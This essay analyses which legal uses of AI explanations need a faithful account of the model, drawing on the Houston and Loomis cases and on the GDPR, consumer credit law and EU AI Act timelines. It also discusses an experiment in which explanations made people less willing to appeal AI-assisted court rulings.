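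The two American courts differed partly because of how much they thought the scores mattered. Houston's lawyers argued that the score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe them, given the district's targets for removing teachers. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge had cited the COMPAS score when ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The state Supreme Court accepted this. The judge's statement is weak evidence that the score had no influence, because people often don't know what swayed them. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, for example, seldom mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated.

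### What each legal use requires

These cases involve several uses of an explanation, and only some of them require a faithful account of the model.

| Legal use | What the explanation must get right | Must it describe the model faithfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which data were used | The data and their values | Only its inputs |
| Contesting an error | The part of the process that went wrong | Yes, if the alleged error is in the model |
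| Giving reasons | The rule and facts on which the decision rested | Only if the model made the decision |
| Proving a fact in court | The reliability of the method for that fact | Only if the fact is about the model |

A plain record is enough to show which data were used. Loomis's 21 answers did this, and a heatmap or a set of SHAP scores would have done it less well. A person can also contest an error in the data without understanding the model, provided that someone can correct the entry and rerun the calculation. An error in the calculation is harder to find, as the Houston teachers discovered. Supporting a complaint that a lender's model penalises people for their religion requires a faithful account of the model.

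Giving reasons is the most disputed use of AI explanations. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) distinguishes how a decision came about from what justifies it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. Even if this is true of the model, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to consider age. Górski calls compliance through such technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification.

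A justification can also hide what happened. If a model rejects someone because of their postcode, an employee could still write in the rejection letter that the applicant's income was below the lender's minimum. Even if both figures are genuine, the letter doesn't give the rule that was applied if the lender regularly accepts people with the same income from other postcodes. A lawful rule is enough as a reason only if it governs the decisions, either because staff follow it or because the model implements it. The justification and the cause of the decision are the same in a simple system that rejects everyone below a published income.

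People who use a method to prove a fact in court need evidence that the method reliably establishes facts of that kind. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, which American courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a trial. The court didn't rule on this because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Even a faithful explanation of COMPAS would not have shown that it was reliable, since only follow-up data on offenders can show how often people with a high score reoffend.

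### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

CK relied on the GDPR, whose right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU court had read this condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Since 20 November 2026, applicants for consumer credit have also been covered by the revised Consumer Credit Directive. They can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision whenever the assessment involves automated processing of their data, even in part.

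The EU AI Act adds three relevant provisions, all mainly about systems it classifies as high-risk, which include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use a system the information they need to interpret its output and use it properly, including its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to the tendency to rely on the system too much. Studies of people at work suggest, however, that having the means to intervene doesn't ensure that anyone will. Górski sets both articles aside because neither gives a rejected applicant an explanation.

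Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain the AI's role in its decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated, so it could help a job applicant whose recruiter looked at an AI's ranking before choosing. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring.

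Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for hiring, credit and similar uses | No, from 2 December 2027 |
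| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | No, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, since 2 August 2026 |

The later date covers medical devices, so it would usually apply to a dermatologist's melanoma classifier. Many older systems may remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules apply to a hiring or credit system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

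It is less certain whether Article 86 already applies, and a court may have to decide. The article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. This suggests that people can already use the right. However, the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". An organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until this framework applies, so Article 86 does not yet cover any system.

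### When explanations discourage appeals

The EU court required an explanation so that people could contest decisions, but an experiment published in November 2026 suggests that explanations can make people less inclined to contest them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

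On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation.

This arguably serves justice. Appeals take time and money, and someone who receives no reasons may appeal out of suspicion alone. An explanation can show them that the court considered the right facts. The Houston opinion quotes an earlier ruling that due process should give people a feeling of fair treatment as well as reduce the risk of mistakes, so trust is a legitimate aim in its own right. The explanations also didn't pacify everyone, since the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

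The opposing argument is that an explanation serves contestability only if it discourages people from challenging correct decisions, not wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong.

| | Wrong rulings appealed | Right rulings appealed | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 10% |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 10% |
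| Explanation that helps people recognise errors | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25% |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. The reassuring one prevents 90 pointless appeals but leaves 10 more wrong rulings unchallenged, while the informative one prevents more pointless appeals and leads people to challenge more wrong rulings. To tell which kind a real explanation is, researchers would have to test it with both correct and mistaken rulings. The reported results don't separate justified from unjustified appeals, and what people say they would do after an imagined ruling may differ from what they do with a lawyer and a real sentence.

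Two of the findings point towards reassurance. The explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the one about the recommendation itself. A general description says little about whether a particular ruling is wrong, and the Houston judge found that kind of information inadequate for checking a score. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is valuable, but a court can show it with an explanation that contains nothing a person could use in an appeal. (These percentages come from a statistical analysis of people's ratings, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the differences between the groups.)

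The experiment is better evidence that explanations make rulings easier to accept than that they help people decide whether to contest them. A court could aim for both by stating which data the AI used, what would have changed its recommendation and how to challenge a mistake. It could also include warnings like those Wisconsin requires for COMPAS. Such an explanation might increase trust less, but a defendant who read that nobody had validated the program on the local population would have a specific point to raise on appeal.
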